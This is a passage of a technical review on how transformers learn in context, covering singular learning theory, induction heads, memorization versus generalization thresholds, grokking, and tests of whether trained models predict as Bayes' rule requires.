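This argument concerns the model that a transformer infers from its context, so it does not explain why training produces G before M. M has the shorter code length on the training tasks because it is the best possible predictor there. G can be better only if the length of the learning algorithm also counts, because M's algorithm contains a table of tasks. Elmoznino and colleagues include this length in their theoretical bound, but the training loss does not contain it. They argue that training on many datasets discourages memorization, which leaves the preference for a simple algorithm to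 the architecture and the optimizer.

### Does gradient descent follow the posterior?

The main objection to singular learning theory as an account of neural networks is that it describes Bayesian posteriors, while engineers train networks by gradient descent. A posterior covers all of weight space, and its probability can shift to a distant region as soon as that region has the lower free energy. A training run follows a single path and may never reach that region. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues concede that SGD does not necessarily find the most probable weights. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models, but its link to stages in SGD training as conjectural.

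Defenders reply that the noise in SGD can turn gradient descent into a way of sampling from a posterior. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) lists conditions under which this works: small steps, batches much smaller than the dataset, and noise whose pattern changes slowly across weight space. Under these conditions, SGD in the long run samples from a tempered posterior, in which a temperature controls how much the data count. The temperature rises with the step size and falls with the batch size. This fits the image-classifier results, where larger steps and smaller batches led to simpler solutions. The similarity between SGD and random sampling in Mingard's experiments also supports the reply.

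Real training may not last long enough for this to matter. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) points out that the outcome can depend on which limit is taken first, zero noise or infinite training time. Without noise, gradient descent stays in the first valley it reaches, however long it runs. With a tiny amount of noise and unlimited time, it can leave that valley and visit others in proportion to their posterior probability. Practical training has some noise and limited time, so it lies between these cases.

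Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, tried to account for regions that SGD cannot easily reach. Late in training, weights drift more slowly than in ordinary random motion, so they modelled SGD as diffusion through a porous material. In their model, SGD settles into a tempered posterior that is more concentrated in accessible regions. Experiments on several networks and datasets supported the diffusion model. But the derivation applies where λ is roughly constant, and G and M differ in λ, so it does not establish how SGD ends up at one rather than the other.

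Larsson (2026) studied movement between solutions with different values of λ in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*. The loss w₁²w₂⁴ from the earlier example is zero along two crossing lines. On the line w₁ = 0, λ is 1/2, and on the line w₂ = 0, it is 1/4. If noisy gradient descent starts on the first line, random movement carries the weights towards the crossing, because the valley around the line widens in that direction. The weights then move onto the second line and stay there. Larsson's theorem suggests that the same pull towards lower λ exists for a very general class of losses.

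This is the most direct argument that gradient descent could prefer simple solutions for the reason the theory gives. Larsson has not yet proved that the noisy process converges to the limiting motion the theorem describes. The theorem also assumes noise of equal strength in every direction and a smooth loss, which excludes some common networks. It describes movement among solutions with equal loss, whereas a transformer that switches from G to M moves to a solution with a lower loss and usually a higher λ. Explaining when that switch happens requires a theory of how fast gradient descent learns each solution.

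## The mechanistic account: circuits and learning speeds

During training, a transformer can build several circuits at once, and gradient descent strengthens them at different speeds. When one circuit predicts well, it lowers the loss, which weakens the training signal for the others. According to the mechanistic account, these speeds and interactions explain whether a network generalizes. A generalizing circuit that forms early can come to perform the task before the network has memorized much, while one that develops slowly may never form. The best-studied generalizing circuit is the induction head.

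### How an induction head works

Transformers move information between positions with attention heads. A head gives each earlier position a weight and takes a weighted sum of their contents. The weights can depend on position (for example, all the weight on the previous position) or on content (more weight on positions that match the current symbol). An induction head combines both kinds of weighting in two layers.

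Suppose the sequence so far is A C B A C A B A, and the network has to predict the next symbol.

1. In the first layer, a head copies each symbol into the position after it. The second position, which holds C, now also records that it came after A. So do the fifth position, which holds C, and the seventh, which holds B.
2. In the second layer, a head at the last position, which holds A, looks for positions that came after A. It finds the second, fifth and seventh and gives each a weight of about one third.
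3. The same head copies the symbols at those positions, which are C, C and B. The network therefore predicts C with a probability of about 2/3 and B with about 1/3.

The circuit stores nothing about any particular source, so it works equally well on sources the network has never seen.

Gibson and colleagues traced this circuit in their transformers trained on Markov chains and found a different one in the networks that had memorized. In the memorizing networks, the first layer also combines each symbol with the one before it, but the second layer averages over all the pairs in the context instead of picking out matches. This average identifies the chain, and a feedforward layer (a block of neurons that processes each position separately) converts it into that chain's stored probabilities. To confirm this, the researchers computed the average on a sequence from one chain and inserted it while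 the network was processing a sequence from another. The network then made predictions as if the sequence came from the first chain.

They also explained why an induction head forms suddenly. The first layer copies the previous symbol and the second layer matches against those copies, so neither helps much without the other. The loss therefore stays almost flat until both parts are fairly strong, then drops steeply. Small statistical regularities help the network through this plateau. For example, a symbol in a random chain is slightly more likely than usual to return two steps later, so attending to the previous symbol helps a little from the start. As their theory predicted, when the researchers removed this regularity by replacing the second-to-last symbol, attention to the previous position grew with the square of training time instead of in proportion to it.

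### Memorizing and copying at different speeds

In *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization during in-context learning*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) worked out how learning speeds could produce a task-diversity threshold. They drew D random items, each a list of 63 numbers, and gave each a fixed label of +1 or −1. Each training sequence contained 100 labelled items followed by a repeat of one of them without its label. Each item shared a position with its label, so a single attention layer could find the matching item and copy its label.

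Nguyen and Reddy's transformer had one attention layer followed by a three-layer feedforward network. With far fewer than 10,000 items, it memorized the labels and failed on new items. With far more, it copied labels from the context and memorized almost nothing. They found that this difference was not caused by the network running out of room to store labels.

They built a simplified model in which the memorizing and copying circuits are independent. The feedforward part sees only the query and memorizes its label, the attention part copies a label from the context, and the model adds their outputs. Two numbers describe the copying circuit. The matching strength m sets how sharply attention picks out the matching item, and the copying strength v sets how much the copied label affects the output. Early in training, gradient descent changes them at these rates:

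rate of change of v = (p/C) × (e^m − cv)

rate of change of m = (p/C) × v e^m

Here C is the number of items in the context, c is a quantity between 0 and 1, and p is the average probability that the feedforward part assigns to the wrong label. At first p is near ½, and it falls towards zero as the network memorizes. Both rates are proportional to p, so memorization slows the growth of copying. In this early period, copying has almost no effect on memorization.

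Copying therefore has a limited budget. If m₀ is the matching strength at the start and v starts at zero, the network learns to copy only if 2p, added up over all the steps of training, reaches about

2.5 × C × e^(−m₀)

When the supply of items is unlimited, the network cannot memorize them, 2p stays at 1, and this expression gives the number of steps before copying appears, up to a constant factor. When the set is finite, the total stops growing once the network has memorized every item.

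To measure this total, Nguyen and Reddy trained the feedforward network alone on datasets of 500 to 50,000 items. The total was finite in every case, so capacity was not the limit, and it grew roughly as D^0.7. Setting it equal to the requirement gives a threshold proportional to C^(1/0.7), or C^1.43. In the full transformer, the measured exponent was 1.41. The test is demanding because the prediction came from networks that had no attention layer and received no context.

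Another prediction was that the mix of labels in the context affects learning. In an ordinary sequence, the query's label is slightly more likely to be the majority label, because the matching item is one of the 100 items in the context. This weak regularity pushes v in the right direction. When Nguyen and Reddy removed it by giving every context exactly 50 labels of each kind, the threshold rose greatly, and many networks never learned to copy.

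Copying would still have solved all of these sequences, and the copying program was no longer than before. The ideal-learner model of Wurgaft and colleagues depends on the loss and compressed size of the two solutions, which this change hardly affects. The model therefore gives no reason to expect such a large shift in the threshold.

The simplified model can also produce transience. Once the network copies well, memorization slows by a factor of about e^v but doesn't stop. If training penalizes large attention weights, v stays large only while copying lowers the loss enough to offset the penalty. As the network slowly memorizes the labels, copying stops helping and the penalty shrinks v towards zero. In the experiments, copying faded only when the penalty was heavier on the attention weights than on the feedforward weights.

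The need for this penalty fits the ideal-learner model, since memorization has no advantage in fit when the items have no noise. It also helps explain why the first transience experiments found the opposite, that a penalty on all weights seemed to preserve in-context learning. Such a penalty affects both circuits, so the outcome depends on which one it weakens more.

### Why runs split near the threshold

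Near the threshold, the total of 2p over training is almost exactly what the network needs to learn to copy, so small differences in the starting weights determine whether it does. Suppose for simplicity that p falls exponentially. The total of 2p over t steps is then T × (1 − e^(−t/T)), which never exceeds T. A network that needs a total of 0.5T learns to copy after 0.7T steps. One that needs 0.99T takes 4.6T steps, and one that needs 1.01T never learns. The required total depends exponentially on the starting value m₀, so networks that differ only in their random seed can fall on either side of the threshold.

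Nguyen and Reddy trained about 250 networks with 9,666 items, close to the threshold. The networks either learned to copy fairly early or had still not learned to after about 450,000 steps, with few in between. The Markov-chain transformers in the later study by Gibson and colleagues split the same way.

The ideal-learner model does not predict this split. At the threshold, it gives M and G equal weight, which may describe the average across runs but not any single network.

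One could repair this by treating the weight on M as the probability that a network ends up memorizing. Mingard and colleagues made a similar claim about image classifiers, which they treated as samples from a posterior. But a network that samples one strategy differs from one that averages both, and individual networks in the balls-and-urns experiments moved gradually from G to M.

Another repair would let the log-odds vary with the starting weights. If the log-odds varied by 10 or more in either direction, almost every network would have a weight close to 0 or 1, and the runs would split. A Bayesian description can therefore fit the split, but only if it adds a variable for the starting weights. Nguyen and Reddy's theory already contains that variable, as m₀, and derives its effect from the training process.

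### Changing one speed at a time

If learning speeds set the threshold, changing how fast one circuit learns should move it. Gibson and colleagues tested this by reducing the gradient on the attention to the previous symbol, which only the induction head needed at that stage of training. This slowed the learning of that attention without changing the network's calculations, and the number of chains needed for generalization roughly doubled.

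This is the strongest piece of evidence for the mechanistic account. The data, the architecture, the loss, and the description length of every available solution all stayed the same. In Wurgaft's model, training speed enters only through constants that M and G share, so the model cannot represent a delay to only one of them.

The researchers also sped up memorization by giving the last feedforward layer the identity of the chain that had produced the sequence, and the threshold rose about tenfold. This fits the learning-speed explanation too, but it is weaker evidence against the normative account. The network no longer has to infer the chain's identity, so the memorizing solution is also simpler, and a preference for simple solutions would also raise the threshold.

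Speed does not explain everything in these networks. Gibson and colleagues had estimated that the network could memorize about 7,000 chains, and they studied a simplified version of the memorizing circuit to find out what limits this capacity. Adding a layer to the part that encodes pairs of symbols made little difference, but removing a hidden layer from the part that turns the average into predictions cut the number of chains at which memorization stopped being advantageous by a factor of ten. Speed and capacity may therefore each explain a different boundary of the diversity threshold.

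Their theory predicts that the time an induction head takes to form grows with sequence length C roughly as C/log C when the network predicts only the last symbol. Training with simple SGD followed this rule, but training with more sophisticated optimizers or other ways of encoding position did not.

### Circuits that compete and share parts

The memorizing and copying circuits in Nguyen and Reddy's model affect each other only through the loss. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* showed that such circuits can also share components in a two-layer network. Its experiments used 12,800 classes of handwritten characters. Each sequence contained two labelled drawings and a query from the same class as one of them.

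As in the earlier work on transience, the networks first learned to copy the label of the matching drawing and later lost this ability. The researchers call the strategy that replaced it context-constrained in-weights learning. If neither the matching drawing nor its label was in the context, the trained networks did little better than chance, so they had not simply memorized the labels. If the correct label was present but attached to the wrong drawing, they nearly always chose it. The network has stored which label belongs to each class, but it can output that label only if the label appears in the context.

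A test with swapped labels distinguishes the two strategies. Suppose a network learned in training that character X has label 24 and character Y has label 25. The test context instead pairs X with 25 and Y with 24. When the query is X, a network that copies from the context answers 25, and a network that uses the late strategy answers 24. Early in training the networks mostly gave the copied label, and by the end they almost always gave the stored one.

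Both strategies end with second-layer heads attending to a label and copying it to the output. They differ in the first layer. During the copying phase, first-layer heads attend to the previous position, which links each label to the drawing before it, as in an induction head. Later they attend to their own position instead, and second-layer heads attend to the label for the query's class.

To check this, the researchers combined layers saved at different points in training. When they put the final second layer into earlier versions of the network, copying rose and fell as it had in the original, except for a short period at the start. When they kept an earlier first layer and updated only the second, the behaviour stayed as it was when that first layer was saved. The switch therefore takes place in the first layer.

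Sharing also helps copying emerge. The researchers trained networks on sequences with random labels, which only copying can solve, and varied where the second layer came from.

| Second layer | Result on sequences that only copying can solve |
|---|---|
| Learned from scratch | Long plateau, very slow learning |
| Fixed, from the end of an ordinary run | Copying appears quickly |
| Fixed, from a run where only the late strategy worked, after roughly 10 to 32 million sequences | Copying appears |
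| Fixed, from the same run, earlier or later | Copying does not appear |

Surprisingly, the first two rows show that copying was harder to learn when it was the only strategy that worked. The second layer in the ordinary run may already have been part of a copying circuit, but this is not needed to explain the difference, since copying had never been useful in the third row's run. As the late strategy slowly develops, it builds a second layer that copying can use with only a small further change. But if the late strategy is already complete, copying never appears, even on ordinary data.

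This is a problem for any model that treats the two solutions as separate hypotheses, each with its own fixed complexity. How easily a network learns to copy depends on which parts it has already built for something else. Compressed file size can't capture this dependence because it measures each solution separately.

In a final experiment, the researchers used the same drawing for the query and its match in the context, instead of two different drawings of the same character. Copying then persisted to the end of training. They had predicted this from a small mathematical model of two strategies with shared parts. In that model, the faster strategy lasts if it is eventually as accurate as the slower one. The ideal-learner model makes the same prediction, so the result does not help choose between the two accounts.

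### Grokking

Another case for the mechanistic account is grokking, in which a network memorizes its training data, performs badly on new data for a long time, and then improves sharply. This is the reverse of transience, in which the network generalizes first and memorizes later.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 113, where numbers wrap around after 112, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all of these right but generalized to the rest only after about 10,000 passes through the data.

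The researchers worked out the algorithm that the trained network used. It represents each number as an angle, like a position on a clock face, and adds two numbers by adding their angles. It then scores every possible answer c for the numbers a and b with a sum of terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

Each term is largest when c is the correct answer. The frequency k sets how many times the angle goes around the circle as a number runs from 0 to 112. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) because with only one, some wrong answers score almost as high as the correct one. For example, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14, where the correct answer scores 1, but it scores −0.99 at frequency 35.

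Nanda and colleagues confirmed that the network used this algorithm by removing parts of its output. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the network clearly worse at its task. Keeping only those five reduced the loss by 70%, so the rest of the output had been slightly hurting performance.

Knowing the circuit made it possible to track its growth during training. The network memorized for the first 1,400 passes. From then until pass 9,400, the addition circuit gradually took over on the training data, while accuracy on new sums barely changed. That accuracy jumped only afterwards, as weight decay removed the memorized answers that had been interfering with the circuit. A network's behaviour can therefore change suddenly even when the circuit behind it developed gradually.

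The network memorizes the training sums before it learns the addition circuit because memorization is faster to learn. The ideal-learner formula could not predict this order. Both solutions fit the training data, but storing the answers to the roughly 3,800 training sums takes about 26,000 bits, far more than a program for modular addition needs, so the formula would favour the addition circuit from the start.

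Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explained why the addition circuit eventually replaces the memorizing circuit. They call a circuit efficient if it produces confident outputs with small weights. Weight decay favours efficient circuits, so a network can lower its total loss by shifting weight from an inefficient circuit to an efficient one. A memorizing circuit needs larger weights for each additional example it stores, while the addition circuit needs the same weights regardless of the training set's size. So there should be a critical training set size at which the two circuits are equally efficient.

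From this, Varma and colleagues predicted a previously unreported effect, which they named ungrokking. They continued training a network that had learned to add, but on only a subset of the same sums. When the subset was below a critical size, accuracy on the other sums collapsed. Forgetting usually involves training on new material, but here the only change to the data was the removal of some old examples. The theory also correctly predicted that the final accuracy wouldn't depend on the strength of weight decay, since both circuits fit the data and only their relative efficiency matters.

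Near the critical size, the theory allows a network either to settle on one circuit or to keep a mixture of both. In 200 runs with slightly larger training sets, at least six ended with a mixture and middling accuracy, and many others had middling accuracy for millions of passes before generalizing. Competing circuits therefore do not always produce a clean split between runs, and whether they do depends on how the circuits interact.

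This explanation resembles the normative account in that efficiency acts as a penalty on complexity, and the final state balances fit against that penalty. It is mechanistic in that it describes the order of events and uses a penalty that can be measured inside the network. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that the explanation is incomplete, because other researchers have seen grokking without weight decay. They suspect that gradient descent itself has a similar bias.

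Later work made the addition circuit look less inevitable. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews evidence that one-layer networks without attention use every available frequency, 56 for a modulus of 113, while transformers use far fewer. Different training settings can also produce qualitatively different circuits. Describing one network's circuit therefore does not explain why training produced it. For two-layer networks without attention, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces the frequencies back to the random starting weights through what it calls a lottery ticket mechanism, and uses this to explain grokking, from memorization to delayed generalization. Varma and colleagues had left open how the starting weights determine which circuit forms and why the generalizing circuit is learned more slowly,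 and this work begins to answer those questions.

### Transience without induction heads

Wurgaft and colleagues object that mechanistic accounts are too specific. Their balls-and-urns networks had a single layer and never formed induction heads, but also generalized first and memorized later. An account of how induction heads appear and fade can't explain this, so Wurgaft and colleagues look for the cause in a trade-off between loss and complexity that all the settings share.

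The objection succeeds against any explanation that relies on one particular circuit, but it is much weaker against an explanation based on learning speeds, which only requires the network to learn a generalizing solution quickly and a better-fitting one slowly. Nguyen and Reddy's network also had a single attention layer, and its copying circuit did not need the two steps of an induction head. Turnbull and Simon's kernel machines, which cannot form new circuits because their features are fixed, also learn the generalizing solution first.

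A similar explanation is plausible for balls and urns. One attention layer can average the draws to get the share of each colour, and the feedforward layer can then turn these shares into a prediction. For G, the function from shares to predictions is almost a straight line, since the predicted probability of a colour rises steadily with its share, while for M it is much more complicated and depends on every urn in the training set. If the feedforward layer learns the straight line first, the network will generalize before it memorizes. The same components would do both, so the two strategies need not be separate circuits.

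This remains a hypothesis, because Wurgaft and colleagues did not measure learning speeds inside their networks. The main drawback of the mechanistic account is that it needs those speeds as inputs. Nguyen and Reddy measured the exponent of 0.7 rather than deriving it, and another architecture or task would probably need a new measurement. The ideal-learner model also needs new constants for each setting, but its formula stays the same.

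Wurgaft and colleagues say that their model does not explain how training produces the trade-off, and they suggest studying gradient descent or the circuits. Gautam Reddy co-wrote their paper and both studies that attribute the diversity threshold to learning speeds. The balls-and-urns task would be a good task for connecting the two approaches. Experimenters could train the feedforward layer alone to turn colour shares into predictions, as Nguyen and Reddy did with labels, and check whether its learning speed predicts when the full transformer starts to memorize.

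## Do trained transformers predict as Bayes' rule requires?

Xie and colleagues gave the standard argument that a trained language model with fixed weights should update on its context as Bayes' rule requires.

### Inferring a hidden concept

In their model, every training document has a hidden concept, such as "short biography". The concept sets the probabilities with which the text moves between hidden states, and each state produces a token. (Statisticians call this a hidden Markov model.) To predict the next token well, a language model has to infer the concept from the text so far. Its answer to a prompt is then an average over concepts:

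P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

But prompts differ from documents. A biography usually moves from a name to a nationality to an occupation. A prompt that lists Albert Einstein as German and then Mahatma Gandhi as Indian jumps from a nationality to an unrelated name. Such jumps are improbable under every concept and could make the wrong concept look more likely. Xie and colleagues proved that the model's most likely answer still approaches the best possible one as the number of examples grows, provided the information each example carries about the concept outweighs the distortion from the jumps.

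Suppose each example is typically three times as likely under the right concept as under a rival, and each jump favours the rival by at most a factor of two. Ten examples then favour the right concept by about 1.5^10, or 58 to 1. If a jump could favour the rival by a factor of four, the guarantee would no longer hold. Longer examples help because they contain more information per jump.

The proof rests on these main assumptions:

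- The model has learned the distribution of training documents exactly.
- The concept behind the prompt is one of the training concepts.
- Under that concept, any hidden state can follow any other, so no prompt is impossible.
- The separator between examples gives little evidence about the concept, and each example starts in a state that could plausibly follow a separator.

Exact learning is by far the strongest of these assumptions. It makes the model Bayesian by definition, so the theorem describes what an ideal learner would do with an unusual prompt and gives no evidence that a transformer is such a learner. The theorem also covers only the most likely answer, not the probabilities.

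Xie and colleagues then trained small networks on 1,000 artificial documents built from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. In-context learning failed when the training documents all shared one concept, and when prompts used concepts absent from training. The second failure agrees with the theory, because a Bayesian learner whose prior covers only five concepts should also fail on new ones.

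Reordering the same four examples also changed accuracy by 10–40%. This alone does not violate Bayes' rule, because consecutive passages in these documents are not independent and their order carries information.

The comparison between architectures is harder to reconcile with the assumption of exact learning. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads one token at a time and keeps a running memory, reached 95.8% accuracy on one version of the task, which requires inferring a concept from the prompt. The largest transformer reached 84.7%, although it predicted ordinary documents slightly better (a loss of 1.33 against 1.35).

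### What would count as non-Bayesian?

Raventós and colleagues called transformers that approach ridge regression (G) "non-Bayesian with respect to the pretraining task distribution". The claim is correct with that qualifier, because M is the best predictor for the training tasks.

They also tested whether the network might be Bayesian but store the training tasks imprecisely, so that its prior is a blurred version of the real one. They replaced each task with a small Gaussian cloud and chose the width that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better than this predictor. The predictor that transformers learned also depended on the task distribution. When the researchers drew the tasks from a Laplace distribution, transformers trained on enough tasks learned the best predictor for that distribution instead of ridge regression.

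Wurgaft and colleagues reply that we should ask under what assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian, because learning G can be optimal under a prior that favours simple predictors.

This reply risks making the word "Bayesian" meaningless. Any predictor is Bayesian under a prior that puts all its probability on that predictor, so if a theorist may choose the prior after seeing the behaviour, no predictor can count as non-Bayesian.

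The claim becomes testable once the prior is restricted. Wurgaft and colleagues allow only two predictors, M and G, and in their formula the weight on M can only grow as training continues. A network would contradict the formula if it drifted from M back to G, or if its predictions were far from every mixture of the two. But these tests apply to a particular model of training, and don't show whether the finished network updates correctly on its context.

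This question is easier to answer when the data are exchangeable, meaning that the order of the observations is irrelevant, as with flips of one coin. By a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, a predictor is Bayesian for some prior over the coin's bias exactly when it gives every reordering of the flips the same probability, for sequences of any length. An experimenter can therefore look for non-Bayesian behaviour without knowing the prior.

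### The martingale test

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested the martingale property, a consequence of exchangeability. This property requires the prediction for the next observation to equal the prediction for any later one, given the same data.

Suppose a coin has landed heads 15 times in 50 flips, and the learner began with every bias equally likely. Adding one to each count gives heads a probability of 16/52, or 0.308, on flip 51. To predict flip 52, the learner can average over the two possible outcomes of flip 51. Heads would raise the estimate to 17/53, or 0.321, and tails would lower it to 16/53, or 0.302. Weighted by their probabilities, these estimates average to 0.308 × 0.321 + 0.692 × 0.302, which is again 0.308.

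Suppose a model gives heads a probability of 0.30 on the next flip. For the flip after that, it gives heads a probability of 0.40 if the first flip is an imagined head and 0.30 if it is an imagined tail. The weighted average of these two probabilities is 0.33, so the model's estimate has risen from 0.30 without any new data. Falck and colleagues call this an introspective hallucination.

They gave language models 50 flips of a simulated coin, had them generate many continuations, and checked whether the predictions drifted. To see how much drift chance would produce, they ran a Bayesian reference model through the same procedure. The language models were Llama 2, Mistral 7B, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all now several generations old.

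| Data | Length of the continuations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 50 coin flips | 25 flips | Most models stayed within the Bayesian range; GPT-4 left it for two of the three coins |
| 50 coin flips | 100 flips | Violations were more frequent |
| 100 numbers from a bell curve | 50 numbers | All models except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the property |
| 80 patients described in words | 40 patients | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only models in this test, both departed from the reference |

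Falck and colleagues also measured how quickly the models became more certain as they saw more flips. For a Bayesian learner, four times as many flips should roughly halve the spread of the estimates. The spread shrank more slowly than this for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, while the largest GPT-3 model and Mistral 7B came closer to the Bayesian rate.

The long continuations are weak evidence because small errors accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of going off course at each flip, it will do so in 22% of 25-flip continuations and 63% of 100-flip continuations. Falck and colleagues make a similar argument and rely mainly on short continuations. The failures on numbers and patients are therefore stronger evidence than the drift over 100 coin flips.

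They conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian, which is a broader claim than the test supports. A language model's predictions are always the correct conditional probabilities of some joint distribution, namely that of the text it generates. The test adds the requirement that flip 51 and flip 60 follow the same distribution. This requirement may not suit a model trained on web pages, where a list of zeros and ones is often something other than a series of coin flips. The results rule out a Bayesian learner that treats the data as exchangeable, but not one with a broader prior over kinds of text.

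Passing the test would not show that a transformer predicts as Bayes' rule requires, either. A rule that moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each outcome passes, because the expected change is zero. But starting from 0.5, heads followed by tails gives 0.495, and tails followed by heads gives 0.505. The order matters, so the rule is not Bayesian for any prior over the coin's bias.

The mixture formula of Wurgaft and colleagues also fails the martingale test. If M and G have equal weights and the two training urns contain 90% and 30% red balls, as in the earlier example, the formula gives red a probability of 0.550 on the first draw and, averaged over the possible first draws, 0.549 on the second. The probabilities differ because the weights on M and G are fixed. The difference is too small to matter here, but it shows that averaging two Bayesian predictors does not always give a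 Bayesian predictor.

### Small transformers and exact posteriors

With artificial data, an experimenter can fix the prior and calculate the exact posterior. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, call such settings "Bayesian wind tunnels". In one of them, every sequence uses a new random pairing of 20 inputs with 20 outputs. The network sees some of the pairs and must predict the output for a new input. After three pairs, 17 outputs remain, and a Bayesian learner gives each a probability of 1/17. There are about 2.4 × 10^18 possible pairings and only 100,000 training sequences, so memorizing the pairings does not help.

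A transformer with 2.67 million weights came very close to the exact probabilities. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ, was 0.0008 nats. In a second setting, where each sequence came from a new hidden Markov model whose probabilities were listed at the start, the divergence was 0.0001 nats. The paper also reports total variation distances of 0.027 and 0.018, which are too large to be consistent with these divergences if both measures cover the same predictions. At least one set of figures probably contains an error, but the differences are small on either measure.

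Other architectures did worse on some tasks. Simple feedforward networks of similar size missed the posterior by orders of magnitude. LSTMs succeeded when they only had to accumulate evidence about something fixed, but failed when the hidden state they had to track kept changing. In a recall test with 16 pairs of symbols, the transformer scored 100%, Mamba (a newer architecture that, like the LSTM, keeps a running memory) scored 97.8%, and the LSTM scored 0.5%, about chance. This test measures lookup more than Bayesian updating.

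LSTMs did poorly on changing hidden states in the experiments of Agarwal and colleagues, but they did well in those of Xie and colleagues. Xie and colleagues trained their networks on the same five concepts throughout, whereas Agarwal and colleagues used a new source for every sequence. Which architecture comes closer to Bayesian prediction evidently depends on the task.

### Choosing the simpler explanation in context

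In those experiments, the network had already learned the kind of source during training. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) tested a network that also had to infer the kind of source. Half of the sequences used an arbitrary pairing of 16 numbers, and the other half used a rotation, which adds the same number to every input and wraps around after 15.

Any single pair fits some rotation, so it is not evidence for or against one. If the pairing is arbitrary, the second pair has a 1 in 15 chance of fitting the same rotation, so a fit multiplies the odds in favour of a rotation by 15. A fit by the third pair multiplies the odds by a further 14, and a fit by the fourth by a further 13.

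| Pairs that fit one rotation | Odds for a rotation | Probability of a rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 1 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 15 to 1 | 0.938 |
| 3 | 210 to 1 | 0.995 |
| 4 | 2,730 to 1 | 0.9996 |

The preference for the simpler explanation arises even though the two classes have equal prior probability. There are only 16 rotations but about 2 × 10^13 arbitrary pairings, so a learner that assumes a rotation makes much more confident predictions, and the rotation explanation gains more support when those predictions are correct.

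A transformer with 2.8 million weights learned to make this choice when the tokens stood for fixed numbers. Its uncertainty, measured as entropy, differed from the exact value by 0.12 bits on average. Dalal and colleagues then relabelled the symbols at random in every sequence and began each sequence with a key to their order. The error rose to 1.28 bits, and enlarging the network to 316 million weights did not help. When the relabelling stayed the same throughout training, the error was only 0.009 bits.

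Relabelling makes no difference to a Bayesian learner that can read the key, so this failure comes from a limit of the procedure the network learned. Reading the key can be learned on its own, since a network trained only to invert a permutation did so perfectly. But a network that had to combine this step with arithmetic scored 18.6%, where guessing gives 6.25%.

The transformer had no such trouble with involutions, pairings that return the original symbol when applied twice. A network can recognize these by comparing symbols, without arithmetic, and the error was about 0.01 bits with either kind of token. The network also accurately distinguished involutions from functions that return the original symbol when applied three times. Neither class contains the other, so a preference for the smaller class cannot alone explain this result.

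Dalal and colleagues gave the same kind of task to frontier language models, which showed the right tendency but made errors about 55 times larger. The comparison is rough because it used few samples and only the probabilities of the top five tokens.

Deora and colleagues (2025) studied a similar choice in *In-context Occam's razor*, between Markov chains of different orders, where the order is the number of previous symbols that the next symbol depends on. They explain the transformers' choices by posterior weights that balance fit against complexity. This is a good test because a higher-order chain can always imitate a lower-order one, so fit alone never favours the simpler chain.

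The free-energy formula from singular learning theory gives the size of the penalty as λ log n, where λ is the local learning coefficient and n is the number of symbols seen. With two possible symbols, a chain in which each symbol depends only on the previous one has two unknown probabilities, and a chain in which it depends on the previous three has eight. λ is half the number of unknown probabilities, so it is 1 for the first chain and 4 for the second, and the penalties differ by 3 log n. After 1,000 symbols from the simpler chain, the odds in its favour are about 1,000³, or a billion to one, up to a constant factor. A transformer that makes Bayesian predictions should then almost ignore everything before the previous symbol.

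### What a small gap in loss can hide

*Learning Source Structure* compares transformers with an exact Bayesian predictor that knows the family of sources and the prior, but not which source produced the current sequence. In the simplest experiment, one network trained on coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8, and another trained on coins with any bias. On sequences from the 0.2 and 0.8 coins, knowing the narrower prior should save 2.290 bits over 256 predictions. The first network saved 2.293 bits compared with the second, so each network had learned the prior it was trained on.

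On harder sources, a network can look Bayesian under the wrong prior. In one experiment, each token stood for a pair of symbols that changed independently, but the network had to infer in each sequence which token stood for which pair. After 1,024 tokens, the exact predictor lost 0.038 bits per token compared with a predictor given a complete description of the source. Two-layer networks lost 0.134 to 0.143 bits, close to the 0.124 bits lost by a Bayesian predictor that ignored the pairs and treated every token as a separate symbol. Eight-layer networks with more training lost only 0.040 bits.

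The paper warns against inferring Bayesian behaviour from a low average loss. On data like the training data, the gap between a network's loss and the exact predictor's is the average divergence between their predictions, so a small gap shows that they agree in typical contexts. But an average gap of 0.01 bits could come from a gap of one bit in 1% of contexts and none in the rest. The average also leaves out contexts that never occur in training, which is how the better transformers of Xie and colleagues could have a low loss on documents and still lag behind on prompts. Nobody can calculate the gap for natural text.

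The paper therefore adds tests in which the exact predictor should behave in a distinctive way:

- After a random relabelling broke the independence of the pairs, the exact predictor kept assuming independence and lost 2.299 bits per token. The transformer lost 2.309.
- When the rules for both halves of each pair changed partway through, the added loss should have been twice that of a change to one half, or 0.345 bits. The transformer's was 0.350.
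- When a token appeared for the first time, the transformer used what it had learned from other tokens in the sources where this helps, and predicted almost uniformly where it doesn't.
- Copying what followed an earlier occurrence of the same token gained the transformer 0.263 bits in one setting, compared with 0.262 for the Bayesian predictor.

The copying figures each have a standard error of almost 0.03, so their close agreement is partly luck. The doubling is a fairly easy test, because any predictor that handles the two halves separately and symmetrically would pass. The relabelling is more informative because it shows that a transformer can predict badly outside its training family in just the way its prior implies, so poor performance on unfamiliar data is not by itself a departure from Bayes' rule.

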